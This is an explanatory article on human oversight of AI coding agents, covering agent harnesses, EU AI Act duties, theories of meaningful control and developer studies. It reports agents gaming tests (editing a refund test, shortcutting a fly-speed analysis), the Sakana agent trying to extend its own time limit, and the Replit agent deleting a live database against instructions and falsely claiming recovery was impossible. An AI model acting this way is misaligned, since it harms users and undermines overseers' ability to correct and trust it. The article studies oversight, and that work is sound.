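# Human oversight of software agents: what frameworks require and what developers do

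## Software agents and the points where a person can step in

A software agent is an AI system that plans, uses tools and changes files or systems to reach a goal that a person has given it. The best-known agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, write and repair computer programs. Human oversight means directing, checking and correcting an agent to prevent or catch its failures. The overseer is usually the developer who started the agent or a colleague who reviews its work.

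Some companies now leave most of their programming to software agents. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AI generates between 70% and 90% of its code, though Anthropic sells one of these agents and so has an interest in the figure. A co-chief executive of Spotify said that the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December. Fortune cautioned that such gains may be harder to repeat at a company like Amazon, where one bad release can affect millions of customers.

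### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

Code completion came first. As the developer types, the program suggests how the line might continue, and the developer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for a system that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment, and does not count code completion as one.

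A chatbot can write a whole program, but it returns only text, which the user must then apply, as Anthropic notes in its glossary. Nothing on the computer changes until someone copies the answer across, whether or not anyone thinks of that step as a safeguard. An agent removes that step by reading files, running commands and making edits itself, while the person may "watch, redirect, or step away".

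*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, distinguishes delegating an action from delegating discretion, meaning the judgment about which procedure will get the job done. A software agent takes over some of this discretion as well as the action, unlike a car's airbag, which takes over only an action.

A large language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, which developers call the harness, carries out actions. Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, described how this works for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the agent's permissions. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes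 any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

One request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Codex also gives the model a tool for updating its task plan, so the plan can change as results come in. Bolin points out that the main output is usually the code the agent has written or edited on the machine. An overseer who reads only the closing message ("I added the file") is relying on the model's short description of a much larger body of work.

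### One run, from request to release

In an invented example of the cycle, an online shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store of files and the history of every change to them. The repository also holds a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run one piece of the shop's software and compare the result with the right answer. One test fails, in which a customer buys a €19.99 item at a 10% discount, pays €17.99 and then returns it. The refund should be €17.99, but the code computes €18.00. The developer responsible for payments asks the agent to find out why the refund test is failing and fix it. This request starts a run, a period of agent work that ends when the agent delivers a result.

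For a request like this, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six likely steps: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. In the shop, the search leads to a rounding function that several parts of the code share, and that a colleague changed last week so that it always rounds up. The agent restores ordinary rounding and reruns the tests. The refund test passes, but a test of card fees now fails. The colleague had changed the function because the card company rounds its fees up. The agent then changes its plan. It puts the colleague's version back, writes a separate rounding function for refunds, and runs the suite a third time, and all the tests pass.

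The agent makes these edits on a branch, a separate version of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the branch's changes to the shared code. The pull request shows every added and deleted line and lets colleagues comment. After someone approves it, someone merges the changes into the shared code, and the shop later releases the new version to production, the live system that customers use. The run also leaves a trace, a record of the agent's steps, tool use and stated reasoning. Claude Code, for instance, writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the developer's machine.

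### Where the developer could have acted

Passi and Singh identify four points at which a person can review or intervene: before delegation, at the planning stage, during execution and at the output. Coding tools divide execution and output further, so the shop's developer can step in at six points.

A person can first step in through the settings. The repository can hold an instruction file that tells the agent about the project and how to behave in it. The developer might have written there that nobody may change the expected amounts in payment tests. Permission rules allow or forbid a kind of action in advance, so the agent does not ask each time. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex with both a sandbox and rules. The sandbox fixes where the agent can write and whether it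 can use the network, while the rules let harmless commands through and can block dangerous ones. Administrators enforce some of the settings so that individual developers cannot override them.

An instruction is text in the prompt, and the model may or may not follow it. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, Claude Code replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear in the process, and recommends putting lasting rules in the instruction file. A sandbox with no route to the live payment system, by contrast, keeps the agent out of that system regardless of what is in the prompt.

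A person can next step in when the agent proposes a plan. Claude Code has a mode in which it explores the code and proposes a plan without editing the source files. In the shop, that plan would have been to restore ordinary rounding. A developer who remembered the colleague's change could have objected before the first edit, but one who had forgotten it would have approved a plan that the next test run proved wrong.

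During the run, the harness may show a permission prompt, which lets the developer approve or reject a single action, such as emptying and reloading the test database before running the suite again. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness stops before every file edit and shell command and waits for an answer. It stops less often in other modes. In recent versions, sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor start by default in a mode where a second model reviews most actions and, according to Anthropic's documentation, blocks the risky ones "instead of asking you". A developer who never changes the settings may therefore see few permission prompts.

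The developer can also interrupt without waiting for a question. In Claude Code, one key cancels the tool call in progress, and a typed correction reaches the model as soon as the current calls finish. But someone has to be watching to step in this way. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the Copilot agent works in the background, in its own temporary environment, for up to 59 minutes a session. Users can also have it start on a schedule or whenever someone files a new issue, so there may be nobody watching at any point in the session.

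A person can next step in when the code is reviewed. The run stops when the model judges the task complete, so its ending is a poor guide to whether the work is right. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the model as handing back "something it believes works". The reviewer of the shop's pull request has the changed lines, the test results and perhaps the trace, and must decide from these whether refunds are now correct.

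Last is the decision to merge and release. Until then a mistake costs the shop some wasted work. Afterwards it costs money, or customers.

This sequence protects the shop only while the run's effects stay on the branch. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo file changes, but Anthropic states that these copies do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. A command that deletes live customer records takes effect as soon as it runs, before review and merge. Only the settings, the plan, a permission prompt or a very quick interruption could prevent it.

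### Between the goal and what the agent does

An agent that runs its own tests still needs oversight because of what Passi and Singh call the goal-plan-execution gap, the space between what a person asks an agent to do and what it does. The agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong. The shop's developer wanted correct refunds but asked for a fix to a failing test. The agent could satisfy that request by editing the test so that it expects €18.00. Every test would then pass, and the shop would overpay each affected customer by a cent. A sound plan can also fail in execution, for example if the command that reloads the test database connects to the live one by mistake.

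Real cases follow the same pattern. Passi and Singh describe a test by Sakana AI in which an agent ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When experiments took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the benchmark marked it correct. The team found the problem only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

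These individual cases show that the gap exists, but not how often it matters. Better models will presumably narrow the gap. Passi and Singh accept that, but argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and the remaining failures are harder to notice.

### The Replit deletion

The failure people cite most readily happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where users build applications by describing them to an agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. According to SaaStr's account, the deletion came after nine days of building, and the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent's instructions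 had included eleven warnings in capital letters.

The technical cause was that the application used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr admits it had never suspected. After its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands against that database. The agent's later output described this as panic, a word that many accounts repeated. That description is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, because models' after-the-fact explanations are often inaccurate or incomplete.

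The agent's output also falsely stated that recovery was impossible. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin did get the data back. He later told Fortune that, knowing what these systems are like, he should have challenged the claim.

Lemkin had little to work with at the six places where a person can act. SaaStr reports that the platform offered no way to enforce a freeze and no way to plan without risking changes. The requirement for human approval was an instruction to the model, and the agent violated it. Reviewing the code would not have helped, because the command acted directly on live data. Lemkin also could not tell in time what the agent had done or when to pause it. Passi and Singh write that "a pause button does not help" unless the user can tell both.

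Replit responded mostly by changing the settings. Within days, its chief executive announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a planning-only mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent's changes to the development database's structure still reach production when the user publishes the application, but the platform first flags those that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. Users are now much better protected than Lemkin was, but they need some knowledge to decide what to approve. If the agent has renamed a table and the user does not confirm the rename when prompted, the table's data is lost.

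Laws and standards deliberately put a person in a position to step in. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people keep control over high-risk AI systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues object that such frameworks assume oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice. They interviewed 17 developers and found four forms of oversight work, which begin before the first request and end with the review of finished code.

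The frameworks set out what an overseer must be able to do. An overseer may fail to do it despite being able to, or may try and be unable to, and the two problems call for different remedies. A developer who could follow a pull request line by line but skims it may need more time or fewer pull requests. Lemkin, who gave the right order eleven times, needed a tool that could enforce it.

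## What law and theory require of the person in charge

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what people must be able to do when they oversee a high-risk AI system, meaning one that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26 adds what the organisation using the system must do for those people. Neither article binds anyone yet, and most coding agents will probably fall outside both. The list is still useful because it is concrete enough to compare with a real run.

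The Act divides the duties between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it. For the online shop, the provider would be the company that sells the agent, and the deployer would be the shop.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build some oversight measures into the product, such as a permission prompt or a sandbox, and leave others to the deployer, such as a rule that a colleague must review every change to payment code. Either way, the overseers must be able to do five things.

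The person in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to spot anomalies. The shop's developer would have to know that the agent can edit tests as easily as the code they check, and that the copies it saves cover files but not databases. An anomaly might be a command meant for the test database that is about to run on the live one.

Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is a modest demand, because a developer who knows about the bias may still skim the agent's forty-first pull request after merging forty good ones.

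The person in charge must also interpret the agent's output correctly. If the agent finishes with the message "all tests pass", for example, the person has to know whether the agent repaired the refund code or just rewrote the refund test to make it pass.

The overseer must be free to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or not to use the system at all. Software teams are well equipped for this because a reviewer can reject a pull request and the repository keeps the history needed to undo a merge. But money the shop has already overpaid to customers is harder to get back.

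Lastly, the overseer must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. Developers can stop coding agents, but not always in a safe state. If a developer stops an agent halfway through moving customer records from one database table to another, some customers will be in one table and some in the other, and the business may be worse off than if the job had finished. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report a similar difficulty in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. At a 2025 research seminar, participants who worked on software for matching job applicants to vacancies listed defining a "safe state" among the challenges for systems that do not operate in real time.

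The article sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing and border control. Otherwise, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the provider is mainly responsible for working out what that means.

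Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden, who gave the legal talk at the seminar, pointed out that the Act covers only some of what people call oversight. It concerns oversight while the system is in use. Interrupting an agent mid-run plainly qualifies. It is less clear whether reviewing a pull request an hour after the run has ended also qualifies, although a reviewer who rejects it overrides the agent's output.

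### What the organisation owes the overseer

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. A developer who cannot read the payment code lacks the competence to oversee changes to it, and one who spots the wrong refund but has no say over the release lacks the authority. "Support" is the vaguest of these terms, but it could well include time. If it does, a developer with thirty pull requests to review in one morning does not have enough support.

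Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the automatically generated logs that they control for at least six months. For a coding agent, these would presumably include the traces of its runs. Employers must tell affected workers before they start using a high-risk system at the workplace.

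Deployers can otherwise organise oversight as they like. According to Lauber-Rönsberg, the overseer can be the employee who uses the system or an outsider, and people who use AI privately have no duty to oversee it. Article 26 does not limit how many systems one person may oversee at once.

### When the duties apply, and to which agents

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. Six days before that, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

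One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the one on human oversight.

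The new dates matter little to most makers of coding agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents. An agent is typically an AI system, and the oversight duties apply to it only if it counts as high-risk. It can count as high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one, or because its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III.

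Writing software is not among those uses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps common kinds of agent to the rules they trigger. It classes agents that screen job applicants as high-risk. It places coding agents under the Act's transparency rules and, where the code goes into products with digital elements, under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on product security. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) likewise concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk.

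Whether an agent is high-risk depends on how directly it could cause harm, not just on how much damage it could do. In its draft examples, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists an AI system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid. A wrong forecast could affect the grid's stability, but the link to harm is not direct. By that reasoning, an agent that maintains a data centre's servers would probably not be high-risk, while one that controlled the building's fire alarms would be. The loss of Lemkin's database would not in itself have made Replit's agent high-risk.

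A coding agent can still fall into the category because of how people sell or use it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents a system as suitable for almost anything, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, counts as intending those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service does not help if the advertising contradicts this. If the shop repurposed its coding agent to rank job applicants, the shop could take on a provider's obligations. Having a person approve the rankings would not change this, because human involvement does not affect the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's reading of the draft. The guidelines will not be binding even once they are final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

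### Guidance written for agents

Europe has little official advice specifically on overseeing agents. The European Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary". Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline on Article 14, but it covers high-risk systems in general.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to limit risks in advance by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It also advises them to keep people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and inform and train users. Its main recommendation on oversight is to define checkpoints where a person must give approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit whether that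 oversight keeps working.

Singapore's advice fills a gap in Article 14, which lists the overseer's abilities but not when to use them. Under that advice, the shop would put a checkpoint before any command that touches the live payment database, and could omit checkpoints before each edit on a branch.

Some legal scholars doubt that the European approach fits agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and neatly separated roles for the people responsible. Agents fit none of these assumptions well, and Gardhouse and colleagues find the oversight provisions ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The lawyers at the 2025 seminar discussed whether the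 Act permits highly autonomous AI in high-risk settings but did not settle the question.

### Control without constant supervision

Philosophers have asked what it means for a person to be in control of a machine that acts by itself. The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

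Tracking requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If those reasons or facts were different, the behaviour should change accordingly. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

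Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine or approve its actions. A well-built system can be under meaningful human control while its operator is asleep, though even someone ready to press the stop button may lack such control. This makes the theory attractive for agents, which are meant to work with little supervision. But it is hard to apply, because someone must first decide whose reasons count. The shop's developer, the colleague who changed the rounding function, the card company and the customers have reasons that do not all support the same way of rounding.

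### The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, began with the overseer's purpose. If the point of oversight is to reduce risk, then an effective overseer is one who is in a position to reduce it. From this they derived the conditions that Langer and colleagues adopted at the seminar:

- Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
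- Epistemic access means that the person can know the relevant facts about the situation.
- Self-control means that the person is in command of their own conduct, and not, say, too exhausted to act on what they know.
- Fitting intentions means that the person actually wants to do the job of reducing risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. People are to blame for letting harm happen if they knew about the danger, could have prevented it and had control over their own actions. Someone who meets these conditions and also intends to prevent the harm is an effective overseer. An overseer without the power to change the outcome is therefore not effective, and cannot fairly be blamed for it.

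These conditions cover the overseer's motives, which Article 14 does not mention. Article 26 covers competence and authority, but not whether the overseer cares about the outcome. A developer whose bonus depends on the number of merged changes could satisfy both articles and still have the wrong intentions.

One weakness of the theory is its vague wording, which requires power to be "sufficient" and access to be "suitable". If a capable, well-meaning reviewer misses a fault, one can always conclude afterwards that the access was not suitable, so no failure could count against the theory. The conditions are useful for design only if someone sets a standard for them before the run.

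### How much of the work the machine has taken over

A third family of theories measures how work is divided between the person and the system. A person is often called "in the loop" if they approve the system's output, and "on the loop" if they monitor the system and can step in. Engineering psychologists have long used finer scales.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The ten-level scale they used for decisions and actions runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves,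 and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 8 it informs the person only if asked.

A coding agent's level on this scale varies by function and by mode. In the shop, the agent gathers and analyses nearly all the information itself. In Claude Code's manual mode, its file edits are at level 5. When a second model reviews the actions instead, most of them move to about level 7 if the developer sees them on the screen, or level 8 if the developer has to look them up in the trace. The merge is still at level 5, because a person has to approve it. Describing the agent only as "supervised" leaves out which of these functions the person still takes part in.

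Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to judge each choice about automation first by its effects on the person, which include mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They did not treat less automation as better. A permission prompt before every file edit does badly on workload, and a fully automatic release does badly on the consequences of error.

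Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang (2025) adapted the idea in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which defines five levels by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and execution with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and gives expertise and preferences when it asks. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something risky. An observer can only watch the agent and stop it.

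They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can still work for an operator, and a poor one can run with only an observer, which is more worrying. The role also determines what the person needs. An approver needs enough context to judge a single action at short notice, while an observer needs a way to notice trouble that the agent has not reported. Within minutes, a user can go from collaborating on the plan to observing the run to approving the merge, and may not realise that the job has changed.

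### Knowledge, observation, control and intervention

Passi and Singh, who designed their account for agents from the start, divide oversight into four components. Knowledge means understanding the agent's capabilities, limits and typical failures. Observation means being able to see and interpret its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its result. Control means directing how it works, for example by restricting its tools or forbidding certain actions. Intervention means pausing, redirecting, rolling back or shutting down the agent in time.

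Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. Lemkin's ability to intervene, for example, was limited because he did not know that development and live data shared one database. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. Agents that finish without interruptions also tend to do better in the market.

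Article 14 is more balanced than those products. Three of its five items concern what the overseer understands or is aware of, and two concern what the overseer can do. A provider that added only a stop button and an approval prompt would cover just the two items about what the overseer can do.

### The shop's run under two theories

The theories can disagree about the same piece of work, such as the version of the refund run in which the agent edits the failing test instead of the code, and the developer glances at the passing test results and merges the change.

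Sterz and colleagues would ask what the developer lacked. The developer had causal power, since they could have rejected the pull request, and apparently had epistemic access, since the pull request showed the edited line in the test. If the developer was worn out after a day of reviews, they lacked self-control, and the remedy is fewer reviews. If they only wanted to close the ticket, they lacked the right intention, and the remedy is different incentives. If the edited line was buried among two thousand others, the developer lacked epistemic access after all, and the fault lies more with the presentation than with the person.

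Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would find an earlier failure, in the agent. The shop had the test to ensure that customers got back what they paid. The agent responded to the wording of the request, not to that reason, so tracking failed as soon as it edited the test. Tracking would have failed even if an alert developer had rejected the change a minute later. Tracing failed too, unless someone at the shop or the agent's maker understood that the agent might do this.

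In the original run, a failing test made the agent restore the colleague's rounding for card fees. The test recorded the colleague's reason in the repository in a form the agent could respond to. Under the tracking condition, writing a good test is a way of exercising control, and it works even when the person who wrote the test is on holiday.

Suppose the agent does all this correctly overnight, with nobody watching. On the tracking and tracing account, the run may have been under meaningful human control throughout, provided that the tests captured the right reasons and someone understood the setup. On the account of Sterz and colleagues, nobody was overseeing the agent until the developer opened the pull request in the morning. The difference has little practical importance for edits on a branch, but it matters for a command that deletes live records overnight, because by morning the overseer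 can no longer prevent the loss.

### What the accounts share

Apart from tracking, which is a condition on the agent, most of these requirements come down to five things that an overseer needs.

| The overseer needs | AI Act | Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | Missing when, for example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the agent | Knowing its capacities and limits; competence and training | Epistemic access | Knowledge | The developer does not know that the agent can edit tests |
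| A clear view of its work | Monitoring; interpreting output | Epistemic access | Observation | The developer sees only the closing message |
| Power to change the outcome | Override and stop; authority | Causal power | Control and intervention | The command has already run on live data |
| Attention | Awareness of automation bias | Self-control | No separate component | A tired reviewer approves a change unread |
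| The right aim | Not listed | Fitting intentions | No separate component | The reviewer only wants to close the ticket |

The scales of automation help show when a person needs each of these things, but they do not add a row. An operator needs them all the time, and an approver needs them whenever a prompt appears.

Lawyers, philosophers and people who watched scientists at work separately reached considerable agreement on what kinds of things oversight requires, but not on how much. If an agent makes 300 tool calls in a run and a developer spends ten seconds on each, checking takes 50 minutes, perhaps longer than doing the job by hand. None of the accounts specifies whether the developer should check all 300 calls, thirty or three, and Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate".

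How quickly the person in charge must be able to intervene is also unsettled. Article 14 sets no time limit for its stop button, and Passi and Singh require "timely" intervention, which in practice means before the damage is done. That may allow a day for a faulty edit on a branch but less than a second for a destructive database command, so the control for such a command has to be in place before the run.

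There is also no figure for reliability. One reviewer might catch nineteen of twenty faults and another only ten, even with the same training, authority and view of the code, and every cell in the table would be filled for both. The legal working group at the seminar concluded that law alone cannot settle what counts as sufficient oversight, and that someone has to make a value judgment. Researchers have begun to consider how to test for the conditions, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. Whether an automated approver could meet the conditions is another question, though Article 14 refers to "natural persons".

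### Green's objection

Ben Green thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, for instance in courts and welfare offices. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies expect. They often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, defer to it when they should not, and override it when it is right. Green argues that because the oversight does not work, its main effect is to make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can buy an unreliable algorithm, assign an employee to oversee it and describe the result as safe. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the employee.

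Green's remedy is to shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency that wants to use an algorithm should first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives should then be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency uses the algorithm.

One reply to Green's criticism is that Article 14 does not let a provider offer a human reviewer in place of an accurate system. It treats oversight as protection against the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and cybersecurity. The seminar participants similarly regarded human oversight as the last layer of protection, closely dependent on the others. But this reply answers only part of the criticism. Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to do their work, and a provider could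 supply every one of the listed means without measuring whether overseers catch anything with them.

Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable but draws a different conclusion. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) borrows from democratic theory, which has long dealt with officials who may be incompetent or badly motivated. Democracies keep the offices but make officials justify their decisions, share power and give it up after a while, and Laux proposes similar principles for people who oversee AI. Passi and Singh also want to take the burden off the individual user. They think builders should make the agent's work easier to inspect and steer, while deployers should provide time, training, authority and independent review. These proposals are close to Green's and differ mostly in sequence. Green wants the evidence before anyone relies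 on the overseer, whereas the seminar's participants expect oversight to become effective only through repeated evaluation and redesign while it is in use.

An argument about government decisions may not fully apply to software. A judge who sees a defendant's risk score may never find out whether it was right, but a developer can run the code and check whether the shop's refund is €17.99. Developers can also undo most of an agent's work before it affects anyone. So the person overseeing a coding agent has a better chance of catching and correcting mistakes than many of the people in Green's study, as long as the tests are sound and the work stays on a branch.

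That advantage disappears when the agent acts on live systems, or when the reviewer relies on tests that the agent wrote or changed. In those cases, a company that cites its human reviewer as a safeguard should provide the kind of evidence Green demands, such as how many planted faults that reviewer catches in an ordinary week.

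## How developers' oversight has been studied

Evidence of the kind Green demands is scarce, because until recently few researchers had studied how people oversee AI in ordinary work. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, most studies either made conceptual arguments or tested people on artificial checking tasks. Since mid-2025, researchers have interviewed, surveyed and observed developers, and one company that makes agents has published figures from its product logs.

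### Four forms of oversight

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 participants in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. They looked for heavy users. Twelve of the participants used agents every day, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers did not offer a definition of oversight. They asked what each person did before, during and after an agent's work, how they spotted mistakes and what made that difficult, and then sorted the answers into themes. Four forms of oversight work emerged:

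- Control in advance means setting limits and giving standing instructions before handing over a task, for example by listing things the agent may never delete.
- Co-planning means working out with the agent what the task requires and how to do it, for example by revising a draft plan or breaking a large job into small ones.
- Real-time monitoring means following the agent as it works and stepping in when necessary, for example to stop one that is stuck in a loop.
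- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the result after the run has ended, for example by reading the changed lines or running tests.

Oversight therefore starts before the first prompt. If the shop's developer wrote in the instruction file that nobody may change the expected amounts in payment tests, that was oversight, even weeks before the refund test failed. Dhanorkar and colleagues concede that some of this preparation looks like ordinary good engineering, but they count it as oversight because participants sometimes said they did it specifically to prevent agents' mistakes. Studies that count only approvals and reviews will miss this work.

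Participants talked most about post hoc review and said they rarely monitored agents in real time. This was probably because they handed over small tasks. On production software, a task typically took the agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute, which left little to watch. A few participants described runs of 15 to 25 minutes, mostly for prototypes.

The other main result is that these developers aimed for good enough oversight instead of trying to follow everything the agent did. Dhanorkar and colleagues explain this with Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people with limited time and attention settle for an acceptable option instead of searching for the best one. A developer might accept passing tests as a sign that the code is correct, or skim a summary of the changes. The researchers consider such shortcuts necessary because agents produce more than a person can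 follow. That may be right, but the interviews cannot show whether this oversight was adequate, since nobody counted the faults that developers missed.

The division into four forms of oversight is partly a product of the method, since asking what developers do before, during and after a run encourages answers in that order. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the scheme a useful organising device, not an exact picture, and two of them at first disagreed about whether control in advance and co-planning were separate forms. But participants distinguished planning from monitoring without being asked to, so the scheme does not only reflect the questions. Permission prompts fit it awkwardly because they appear during the run, but a developer can answer one without having watched anything that came before.

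The sample is also narrow. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and Microsoft owns GitHub, whose agent most of the participants used. The researchers did not plan this, but developers elsewhere were reluctant to talk because of confidentiality agreements and competition between firms. The twelve came from separate teams, and the other five described similar experiences, but five people are a small comparison group. Most participants also worked at well-funded companies, where the cost of running an agent hardly affected their decisions.

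### Fieldwork in a laboratory

Passi and Singh visited a computational biology laboratory and observed people there instead of relying only on what they said. The laboratory tests agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on repeatable research tasks. Its team fixes the conditions in advance, runs the agents without watching them continuously, and then examines the outputs, traces and logs. The meetings Passi and Singh cite took place between October and December 2025.

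This team's job is checking, and it sets the criteria for a correct answer. That helps explain how it found that an agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, which a developer with a deadline could easily have missed. The fieldwork is good evidence of what careful checking can find and how much work it takes, but weak evidence of how often developers check that carefully. Passi and Singh do not say how many people they observed.

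They divide oversight into three practices, one of which, "steering", combines control in advance with co-planning. Their scheme otherwise closely matches the one from the interviews, but Passi worked on both studies, so the match is not independent confirmation.

### How common each approach is

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a survey to try to find out how widespread oversight practices are, since seventeen interviews can show only that a practice exists. The researchers first interviewed 18 practitioners, half of them in Sweden, between June and August 2026. They then turned the recurring answers into options for a survey of 115 other people. Eight respondents said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about permissions and oversight, where they could choose more than one approach.

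| Approach to oversight | Share of the 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt or redirect the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The share of respondents who said they interrupt the agent and the share who said they let it run add up to more than 100%, so at least ten people must have chosen both. A developer may follow a change to payment code closely but leave the agent alone while it writes routine tests, and 70.1% of respondents said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. The approaches are probably better described as habits that one person switches between than as types of developer.

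The survey supports the idea that oversight starts early, since about half of the respondents set limits in advance. It does not report on co-planning. Interrupting was the most common approach in the survey, which seems to conflict with the 2025 interviews, where people rarely monitored their agents. The year between the studies may explain some of the difference, and so may the form of the question. Someone who stops an agent once a fortnight can truthfully tick the box for interrupting, but might not mention it when describing a normal day.

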